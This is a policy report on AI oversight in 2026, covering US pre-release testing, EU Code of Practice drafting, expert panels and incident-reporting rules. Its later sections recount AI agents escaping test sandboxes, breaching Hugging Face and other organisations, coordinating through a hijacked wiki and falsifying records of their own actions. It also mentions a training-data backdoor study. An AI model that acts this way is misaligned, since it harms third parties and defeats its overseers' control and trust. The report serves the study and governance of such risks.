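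Critics on the right have reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as establishing involuntary preapproval. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was "concocting" a licensing regime more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach.

The administration says the programme is voluntary. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) notes that, besides the disclaimer in the order, a White House social media post denied that the government was conducting oversight of AI models. One official told Axios that innovation was the top priority but that "our hands were tied" over Anthropic. The controls did come from export law and lasted less than three weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a request.

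Conner's description still seems more accurate for the few companies with the most advanced closed models. A company that had just watched a competitor lose its best product on 90 minutes' notice would take a large risk by refusing a similar request. But an ordinary licensing system would be better for those companies in some ways, because it would normally have published criteria and a way to appeal. Just Security argues that a mandatory version would need authority from Congress, which would also give legislators a chance to set limits.

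Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other risks. The company objected to the process. Rasser (2026) similarly complains in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no trusted, standard way to evaluate these risks and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem.

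### The unpublished framework

The White House finalised its voluntary framework around 1 August and decided not to publish it. Outsiders know about it mainly from people who attended briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. While the government reviews a model, the developer must limit its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, and no single office is in charge.

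Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the one they plan to release. This makes the results more relevant to what customers will use, but it leaves little time to fix serious problems. It also does not address risks that arise during development, which AISI considers a growing concern.

The framework excludes open-weight models, which is strange if the aim is to prevent irreversible mistakes. A company can switch off a closed model but can't recall an open model's parameters from everyone who has downloaded them. The administration may have reasoned that the best open models are less capable, but AISI's figures suggest that this reasoning holds for only a few months at a time.

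Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies. Three weeks after Protect Democracy filed four Freedom of Information Act requests, no agency had produced a record. One had replied that it would need more than the usual 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy points out that the order classifies only the benchmarking process, and argues that the framework appears to be unclassified. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government was still withholding the framework.

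### A call for mandatory testing

In September 2026, 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of advanced AI models and raised the possibility of an international body. The statement doesn't bind developers, so each government would still need a law requiring tests, or an agreement with the others about who conducts them.

Access may be the greater difficulty, since American companies make most of the leading closed models. Under the June order, the US government helps choose who gets a covered model early, and Axios found it unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says it is unresolved whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments at all. If it does, even AISI could lose some early access, and a new international body would start in a weaker position. That body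 could still test open-weight models without permission.

### How outside researchers take part

A researcher who wants to influence government tests can join the staff of either testing body. AISI is the more stable employer. Staff may get to test unreleased models, but they usually can't publish everything they find.

Outside groups also work with the testing bodies. AISI funds research through grants, including those of its Alignment Project, and CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying sensitive data without copying it. Contractors can help build practice networks or attack safeguards. Some of the work leads to joint papers. In October 2025, for example, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant a backdoor in a language model. The number was roughly the same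 for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. This finding was useful to governments because it suggested that attackers might not need to control a larger share of the data to corrupt a larger model.

Sharing tests and software may be the most direct way for research to affect government testing. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and CAISI used Inspect's standard agent to test DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI also built its hacking benchmark from 285 challenges on a platform that Arizona State University developed. Kimi K3's combined hacking score came entirely from Carnegie Mellon's ExploitBench. A few university researchers shaped what two governments told the public about a model, without needing a government job or a security clearance.

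### What secrecy costs researchers

Testers have good reasons to keep some material secret. Developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and a realistic hacking test may contain instructions that criminals could use. DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse on private tests, which shows why a government wants private tests of its own.

But secrecy also makes mistakes in a test harder to find. Suppose the NSA has 100 hidden tasks and treats a model as dangerous if it solves half of them. If 20 tasks are faulty and nobody can solve them, a model that solves 45 has solved 56% of the valid tasks but still falls below the threshold. Researchers often find errors like this in public benchmarks, but only the few people allowed to see a classified test can check it for them.

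Researchers outside government also can't tell which of their methods officials use or which questions remain unanswered. They may repeat work the NSA has already done, or neglect a problem because they assume someone has solved it. Independent testers can't compare their results with the government's, as they could when Irregular and CAISI both tested GLM-5.2. Semafor also reported concern in the industry that companies the White House hadn't briefed might stay out of the framework because they knew too little about it.

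Much of this secrecy isn't necessary to protect the tests. CAISI kept PortBench's questions private but published each model's score, the computing budget and how it combined the results. The NSA could disclose the number of tasks it uses, the types of ability they measure and the uncertainty in the scores without revealing the tasks themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening EO 14409's Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment* also proposes independent assessment and published criteria for choosing trusted partners, neither of which would require the government to release a hacking test.

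## How expert drafters, panels and advisers shape the rules

Few people outside the US government know whose methods the NSA uses in its classified tests. The EU has been more open about its experts. The people who wrote the Code put their names on the drafts, and the 60 experts who now advise the AI Office on enforcement are on a public list. Other researchers reach governments through international reports, testimony and temporary government jobs, where their influence is usually harder to trace.

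### How 13 experts wrote the Code

In September 2024 the AI Office chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs for four working groups. Four of these people handled transparency and copyright. The other nine wrote what became the Safety and Security chapter, with three each on risk assessment, technical safeguards and governance. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office selected the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise, experience and independence, which included having no financial interests in the outcome.

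Several of the Code's chairs and vice-chairs already worked on the problems it had to solve. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Anka Reuel, whose 2024 paper had urged researchers to help governments fill gaps in their knowledge, was a vice-chair of the governance group. Campos (2025) notes in *The EU Code of Practice* that Nitarshan Rajkumar, a vice-chair under Bengio, had co-founded Britain's AISI. Campos runs SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' safety frameworks.

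Everyone else had to persuade the 13 experts who drafted the code. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). An opening consultation drew 427 submissions. The first draft, in November 2024, drew 354 responses, and the second, a month later, drew 336. When the third draft came out in March 2025, participants had less than three weeks to comment.

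The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline and about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. The process took ten months, which was too short for anyone who needed a year to run a new study, but a researcher with a finished result could get it to the drafters within weeks.

### What changed between drafts

The second draft attached "key performance indicators" to its measures, to show how a company's compliance could be judged. The drafters dropped them from the third draft, tightened the reporting commitments instead and told participants not to expect the indicators back. The third draft had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, compared with ten in the final version.

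A few words can change whether a company may proceed with a risky model. In the third draft, signatories committed to compare a model's risks with criteria they had set beforehand, and to use the comparison "to inform the decision" about developing, selling or using it. Under that wording, a company could find a risk unacceptable and go ahead anyway. In the final Code, signatories commit to base the decision on whether the risks are acceptable, and Measure 4.2 lets them proceed only if they are. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the third draft also left the details to its measures.

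Campos thought this rule would matter in practice. In August 2025, he read Anthropic's policy as allowing the company to reach one of its risk thresholds before its long-term safeguards were ready and rely on temporary ones instead of stopping. He believed the Code would prevent that. His claim seems too strong, since a signatory could still argue that temporary safeguards make the risk acceptable, but it would have to defend that argument in its Model Report.

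It's much harder to find out who caused a change. The chairs credited feedback with "substantial changes", but only in general terms. If an interpretability researcher had asked for the broader definition of "state of the art" that appears in the final text, for example, they couldn't show that their request had led to it.

### The dispute over industry access

The companies that the Code would govern had more contact with its drafters than most participants did. Campos counted more than ten workshops that the chairs led just for model providers. In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued that this gave large technology companies privileged access. They complained that civil society groups could do little in the much larger general meetings except submit written questions and vote for other people's.

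The main reply is that the AI Act itself gives providers a special role. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite them to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". A more practical reason for the workshops is that few people know much about managing the risks of the most advanced models, and many of them work for the companies that build the models. A drafter who wants to know how long a test takes will probably have to ask someone who has run it.

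This justifies holding workshops, but it doesn't explain why independent researchers couldn't attend. A company that says a test is impractical has an obvious stake in whether the test is required, and an outside evaluator could have challenged the claim.

The final text gives mixed evidence about who benefited. The companies got rid of the performance indicators, and the Code lets them set their own risk tiers. But it also requires outside testing and protects evaluators who publish their findings after release, and neither is an obvious request from industry. Meta attacked the Code and refused to sign it, so even if companies captured the process, not all of them got what they wanted.

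### Who sits on the Scientific Panel

Four of the Code's 13 authors now help enforce it. Bengio, Matthias Samwald, Céline Castets-Renard and Markus Anderljung are members of the Scientific Panel, which the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026. They know what the drafters meant by the Code's vague phrases, which should help the AI Office, but they may be slower than a newcomer to see that a measure they wrote isn't working.

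The European Commission opened its call for candidates in June 2025 with *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), and applications closed that September. Successful applicants then waited more than eight months to be appointed, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Members serve renewable two-year terms. Qualified candidates who are not selected go on a reserve list, which the Commission can use to replace members who leave.

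The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members and requires at least four-fifths of them to be nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. No more than three can come from any one of those countries. Eleven of the current 60 members, one fewer than the limit, are from elsewhere, including Canada, China, the United States and Britain. Most members work in universities, according to the European Commission, and the others work for public bodies, independent research organisations or civil society groups. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

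Members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. During their term they can't work for or have a contract with a provider if this could affect their impartiality. They must also declare any interest that someone might reasonably think compromises them, including relevant interests of close family, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

The rule on contracts is less clear for people whose employers work for AI companies. For example, Marius Hobbhahn, a panel member, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The regulation mentions contracts between a provider and the expert, but not between a provider and the expert's organisation. It deals with such cases mainly by requiring disclosure and having the Commission consider conflicts of interest when it assigns each task. This is probably a sensible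 compromise, because a stricter rule would exclude many of the people who have tested an unreleased model, but it depends on officials reading the declarations carefully.

The panel is less independent of the AI Office than of the companies. The AI Office and the Commission's in-house research centre run the panel's secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission decides who works on each task after consulting the chair. Members are paid for tasks the AI Office requests, but the regulation provides only expenses for work they start themselves.

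### What an alert obliges the AI Office to do

The panel's two formal powers are to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model and to ask that a provider be sent a request for information. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel must have reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk before issuing an alert. An alert on the second ground could bring a model under the stricter rules even if its developer had never notified the Commission.

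| | Qualified alert | Information request |
|---|---|---|
| **Support needed** | A majority of members (31 of 60) | A third of members (20 of 60), for a request by the member leading a task |
| **What the panel must show** | The relevant facts and its reasons for concern | That it can't do the task without the information and asks for no more than it needs |
| **Time for the AI Office to respond** | Two weeks | Two weeks |
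| **If the AI Office agrees** | It can demand information, evaluate the model or request corrective measures | The Commission can send the request to the provider |
| **If it doesn't** | It closes the alert | It must give the panel its reasons |

An alert therefore requires the AI Office to make a decision, but not to act against anyone. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the office can ask for more information first. The regulation doesn't require the office to explain why it closed an alert, although the office must explain why it refused an information request. That seems the wrong way round, since an alert is the more serious step and needs more votes.

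Suppose a panel member suspects that the safeguards of Heron, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, fail much more often than Heron claims in its Model Report. The member leading the task (the "rapporteur") asks for Heron's test logs, with the support of 20 members. The AI Office takes two weeks to agree, and Heron takes four to answer. Only the rapporteur and up to two contributors may read the logs. They then draft an alert, and the panel takes a week to vote. At least 28 of the 31 members needed for a majority must rely on their colleagues' account of the logs. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, which brings the total to nine weeks.

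The panel could save six of those weeks by relying on public evidence. Published research therefore has an unusually direct route into enforcement, because a good paper showing that a model's safeguards fail could support an alert without any confidential documents. The AI Office can also act on its own initiative at any time, and should do so in an emergency.

Researchers who aren't on the panel can also contribute through public-interest hearings on particular subjects. The chair can have the secretariat organise a hearing if at least three members ask, and the Commission must publish its conclusions. The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate models on its behalf, which may be their best chance of getting legally enforceable access to a company's model.

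### From a meeting in October to questions in November

The panel's first visible influence came through ordinary advice. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The meeting covered recent incidents in which models had escaped their developers' control, whether models are becoming harder to monitor, and "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps build more capable AI.

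After that meeting the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to say how often their models had breached containment, whether any breach affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. Uuk relays a report that the Commission also asked about new models becoming technically harder to monitor.

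This is the clearest recent case of outside experts contributing to enforcement. The process took at most about six weeks, and the companies received questions that independent scientists had helped to write. The question about monitoring covers a subject of the October meeting, though the AI Office might well have asked it anyway. Neither the panel nor the Commission has said which questions came from whom.

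The AI Office was already using these powers before the special meeting. It sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The panel improved an inquiry, but the value of that depends on the answers, which remain confidential. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at all. If it doesn't, better questions won't help the AI Office much.

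The panel first met in person on 23 November. The AI Office briefed members on the first enforcement actions and the topics on which it wanted scientific advice, and invited them to suggest others. Members spent the afternoon planning work on evaluations, hacking, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The European Commission's account of the meeting mentions no alert or finished opinion. Nearly six months after its appointment, the panel was still deciding what to work on first, although it had already helped with an ongoing inquiry.

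Companies and civil society groups have a separate body, the Advisory Forum. At a meeting in November, its members elected one co-chair from each side and discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for their advice. According to Uuk, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Moës attended to discuss how the two bodies could work together.

### The International AI Safety Report

Drafters and panel members advise one regulator about one law, while the International AI Safety Report is written for governments in general. It reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. Governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the report. Bengio chairs it, and AISI provides its secretariat.

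The latest full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026, before a summit in India, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU and the UN, nominated people to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers have the final say. The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support it. Even so, the United States backed the first edition, in January 2025, but not the second.

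Some researchers are invited to write or review, but most contribute by publishing work that the writers cite. The process suits findings that several groups have confirmed better than it suits fast-moving events, so the team published two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025. The February 2026 edition came out before Anthropic announced Mythos and the summer's loss-of-control incidents, so an official who relied on it alone in December would have missed the events that worried governments most.

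The International AI Safety Report's influence is easiest to trace in California. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked a group of academics and policy experts to advise the state on the most advanced models. Their final report, in June 2025, cited the International AI Safety Report among many other sources. It recommended more transparency, reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluation. Senator Scott Wiener then expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, to include transparency and incident reporting, and Newsom signed it that September. The legislature's findings refer to the group's work.

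The bill changed within weeks of the California experts' report and in the direction they had recommended, which is good evidence that they affected the law. The evidence that the international report affected it is much weaker, since that report was one source among many. The legislature took only part of the California experts' advice, since SB 53 doesn't require outside evaluation. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, was also a vice-chair for the EU Code, so some similarities between the two sets of rules may come from the same people working on both.

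### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI by a resolution of 26 August 2025. The panel has 40 independent experts from all regions, and Bengio is a co-chair. The Secretary-General nominates the members and the General Assembly approves them, so the panel has wider political backing than most expert reports.

The panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, almost 13 months after the resolution. It covered the July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), three conditions that researchers had long warned about occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

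The panel considers two explanations. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity, which better practice could fix. The more worrying one is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did. In that case, safeguards designed today may fail once agents understand them well enough to plan around them. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't take the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control.

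It concludes that governments need to look at agents as well as models, and that assurance should cover both the AI and the system around it. This is relevant to the EU, whose strictest duties apply to models. A model that passes its tests can still cause trouble when someone gives it tools, a long task and a badly secured network. The Code includes a model's access to tools among the things companies should consider, so the AI Office could act on some of this advice without a new law.

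The brief took about two months, which is fast for an international body, and the panel published it unedited so that world leaders would have it for their meeting in New York. No government has to respond to it. The panel could fill the gap between editions of the International AI Safety Report if it keeps up this speed, but one brief is little evidence that it can.

### Testimony

Two days after the brief came out, Bengio spoke to the UN Security Council. According to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), France, which held the presidency that month, had convened the council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The other speakers were the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face.

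Bengio told ambassadors that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. Responding to suspicions that AI companies' warnings are marketing, he said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition traps them, saying that "the race is not a law of nature" and that they could slow down if they chose to. He called for governments to license the most advanced AI.

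Testimony is the quickest way for a scientist to reach people with power, but it requires an invitation, and invitations tend to go to people who are already famous or who run the companies under discussion. At this meeting, every speaker except Bengio led a company that had either developed the agents involved in the incidents or been targeted by them.

There is little evidence that the speech changed policy. In the same month, 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing, but governments usually take more than a few days to agree on such a statement. The Security Council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

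In July 2023, Bengio testified before a US Senate subcommittee with Dario Amodei and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Less than two months later, the subcommittee's Democratic and Republican leaders proposed a licensing system for advanced AI. Congress never passed it. The hearing may have helped put licensing on the agenda, but three years later Bengio was asking for much the same thing in New York.

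Bengio helped write the Code, chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's Scientific Panel. His prominence makes it easy to overestimate how much these bodies agree, because the other experts on them have their own views and can outvote or contradict him. Still, when all four express concern about loss of control, a government shouldn't treat this as four independent findings.

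### Fellowships and secondments

A researcher who isn't well known may have more influence by working inside government. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in the US Congress since 1973, and later in federal agencies, normally for a year. The programme generally requires a doctorate and US citizenship, and people apply in the autumn for jobs that start the following September. TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service run similar programmes for people who know about technology.

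A secondment lets an expert work for a government while keeping a job elsewhere. Under a 1970 US law, universities and some nonprofits can lend staff to federal agencies for up to two years, extendable by two more. The European Commission also borrows experts, mainly from national governments and usually for up to four years.

A fellow has an advantage over an expert who testifies because the fellow is there when small decisions come up. A legislator's office might have an afternoon to decide whether a bill should define a frontier model by computing power, revenue or research spending. A fellow who understands the options can explain them before the deadline, while an outside expert would probably not hear about the question until the bill was public.

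The effect of that work is hard to measure because a fellow's memo becomes a line in a bill under a legislator's name, and nobody outside the office knows where it came from. Programmes can count how many fellows stay in government, but this doesn't show that the fellows improved a decision. Their careers provide some indirect evidence. Campos notes that both Rajkumar and Alexander Zacherl, another vice-chair, had worked on AISI in its early days, so the EU's drafters included people with direct experience of setting up a government testing body.

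Fellowships also raise questions about independence, because outside funders often pay the fellows. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives heavily to work on catastrophic AI risks, was funding Horizon fellows in congressional offices that dealt with AI. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination. Horizon's defenders could reply that Congress has very few technical staff and that the fellows answer to the offices they work in. Both points are reasonable, but the EU's panel members must publish their interests, and a similar rule for fellows would help outsiders judge their independence.

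## How incidents, complaints and whistleblowing reach regulators

Advisers can only help with problems they know about. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face published the first account of the incident before it knew whose models were responsible. The EU and several US states require developers to report some incidents, but a developer first has to notice the incident and conclude that it meets a legal definition.

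### Deadlines in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act tells the makers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code sets out a sequence for signatories, starting with detection. Besides checking its own logs, a company can look for incidents in news and police reports, social media and research papers, and it should tell users and business customers how to report problems. Once it learns that its model was involved, its deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

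| Type of harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A power failure is treated as more urgent than a death, probably because a failing power grid can keep causing harm that authorities may still be able to limit.

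The first report covers what happened, whom it harmed and how the company is responding. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report analyzing the cause is due within 60 days of the resolution. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

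The deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware of its model's role in an incident. A company with poor monitoring can therefore report an incident months after it happens and still meet the deadline.

### Deadlines elsewhere

California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to tell the state's emergency services office. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that this is not the same as telling the public. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. New York will allow 72 hours when its law takes effect in January 2027.

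New York's deadline is tighter than most of the Code's, but it applies to far fewer incidents. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, with four categories. Three require actual harm, from bodily injury to a catastrophe with mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if it does so outside a test designed to elicit the deception and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

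If a model permanently disabled a power company's control system, causing $200 million in damage but no injuries, a signatory of the Code would have two days to report it. In California, the developer might not have to report it at all unless the model had also deceived the developer.

More general laws fill some of the gaps. Under EU and British data-protection law, an organisation that suffers a personal-data breach normally has 72 hours to tell its regulator. HSF Kramer (2026) confirms that this still applies when the attacker is an AI agent. In that case the report comes from the breached organisation, which may know nothing about the model behind the agent. China's general cybersecurity rules give most network operators four hours to report a relatively serious incident.

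### What happened in the summer of 2026

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack with their usual safeguards reduced. The models were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can now use, also took part.

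OpenAI had several chances to stop the Hugging Face breach. In late May, one of its teams saw models reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. When the models' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the leaders handling it didn't realise how significant the messages were. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed the tests.

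Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found that its own models had carried out the attack.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its past test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in six of those runs, affecting three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside evaluator hosting the tests, had left the connection open. The most serious case exposed several hundred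 rows of a company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 worked out in that case that the target was real and carried on, while a newer research model in another case stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Earliest sign or incident** | May | April |
| **Company identifies its models' role** | 20 July | 24 July |
| **Company notifies those affected** | By 21 July | 27 July (one could not be reached) |
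| **Company tells the public** | 21 July | 30 July |
| **What led to the discovery** | A security alert, after the victim's disclosure | A review of old test records |

Both companies went public within a week of understanding what had happened. Most of the delay came before they understood it, so a shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference. Better monitoring would have helped much more, as would a rule inside OpenAI that any unexpected internet access must be reported to someone with the authority to stop the test.

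The two Anthropic victims that the company managed to reach had not noticed anything. If Anthropic hadn't looked, they might still not know.

### How regulators found out

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained about the OpenAI case that "we learned of it from a corporate blog" (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not say which ones or when. By 1 August, the European Commission was discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic (Reuters, 2026, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

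Later discoveries support Benifei's complaint. In the spring, OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and exchanged messages there for two months, in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, though Reuters had established that its leaders knew about it weeks earlier. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that on 7 September the Commission said it had received an incident report but would not say when OpenAI had sent it.

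Another incident occurred in May, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software repository. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report required by the AI Act. On 18 September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test.

The wiki case also exposed a gap in the Code. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the case fits neither the category for security breaches nor the one for serious harm. A regulator worried about loss of control would want to know that thousands of agents ignored their instructions for two months, even if nobody can identify a victim.

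In California it's doubtful whether OpenAI had to report even the Hugging Face breach. KQED reported that the state's law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion seems narrower than that. It covers tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was measuring hacking ability. In July Arnold and Llerena couldn't tell from public information whether the models had tried to hide what they did. METR and Redwood Research, which reviewed the incident at OpenAI's request, have since found that the agents worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions, which makes deception much easier to establish. Whether the incident showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk" is harder to settle. A state lawyer could quote OpenAI's description of it as a "warning shot", but the company could reasonably argue that no catastrophe was close.

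Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws would not cover these events. He wants legislators to expand those laws. OpenAI has promised a voluntary disclosure framework, but this approach is least likely to work for the incidents a company most wants to hide.

American authorities have instead used investigative powers that don't depend on an incident report. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena. In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). These demands can produce far more detail than a short report to the state, but officials can send them only after they learn that something went wrong.

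### What the AI Office can do

The EU gained stronger investigative powers on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and answers from a provider. Under Article 92, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so if those documents and answers are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or if the AI Office needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can request access to the model through an API or by other means, including access to the source code.

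Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding. Article 101 sets the fines. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing an information request, or giving an incomplete or misleading answer, is enough for a fine, even if the Commission never proves another breach.

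A recall would achieve little in the Hugging Face case. According to OpenAI (2026), the main model was never on sale, and the company has already deactivated and encrypted it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can say they have moved on to a different model. He suggests that regulators clarify what else they could require, such as restricting a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem. Such a restriction would address the actual failure in the Hugging Face case.

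The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan counted 36 in the unit that evaluates models, about one for each model above the 10^25 threshold in mid-2025. Most staff in the office's AI safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work*. Their expertise is right for these incidents, but they also have to read Model Reports and follow new releases. Benifei has called for more resources and political backing for the office.

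### The first information requests

On 24 August, the AI Office sent requests to more than 30 providers, asking about security, outside testing and how companies monitor models after release. Mätzler, whose firm represents some of the providers, says the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but weren't simple. Makers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55.

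OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies further requests in October, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). These requests included questions from the Scientific Panel.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

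The requests show that the AI Office can send detailed questions within about three months of an incident. It's too early to say whether it can do anything with the answers, partly because the companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply.

### Whether the Act covers an escape during testing

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on models before they are placed on the market or put into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to this activity. He considers it a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. CEP's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* gives a similar interpretation of the exemption and adds that the reporting duty in Article 55 also depends on market access.

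The Commission accepts that it can't police ordinary testing, but an official told Euronews that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. It also told Soares that developers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply throughout a model's life, starting with its main pretraining run.

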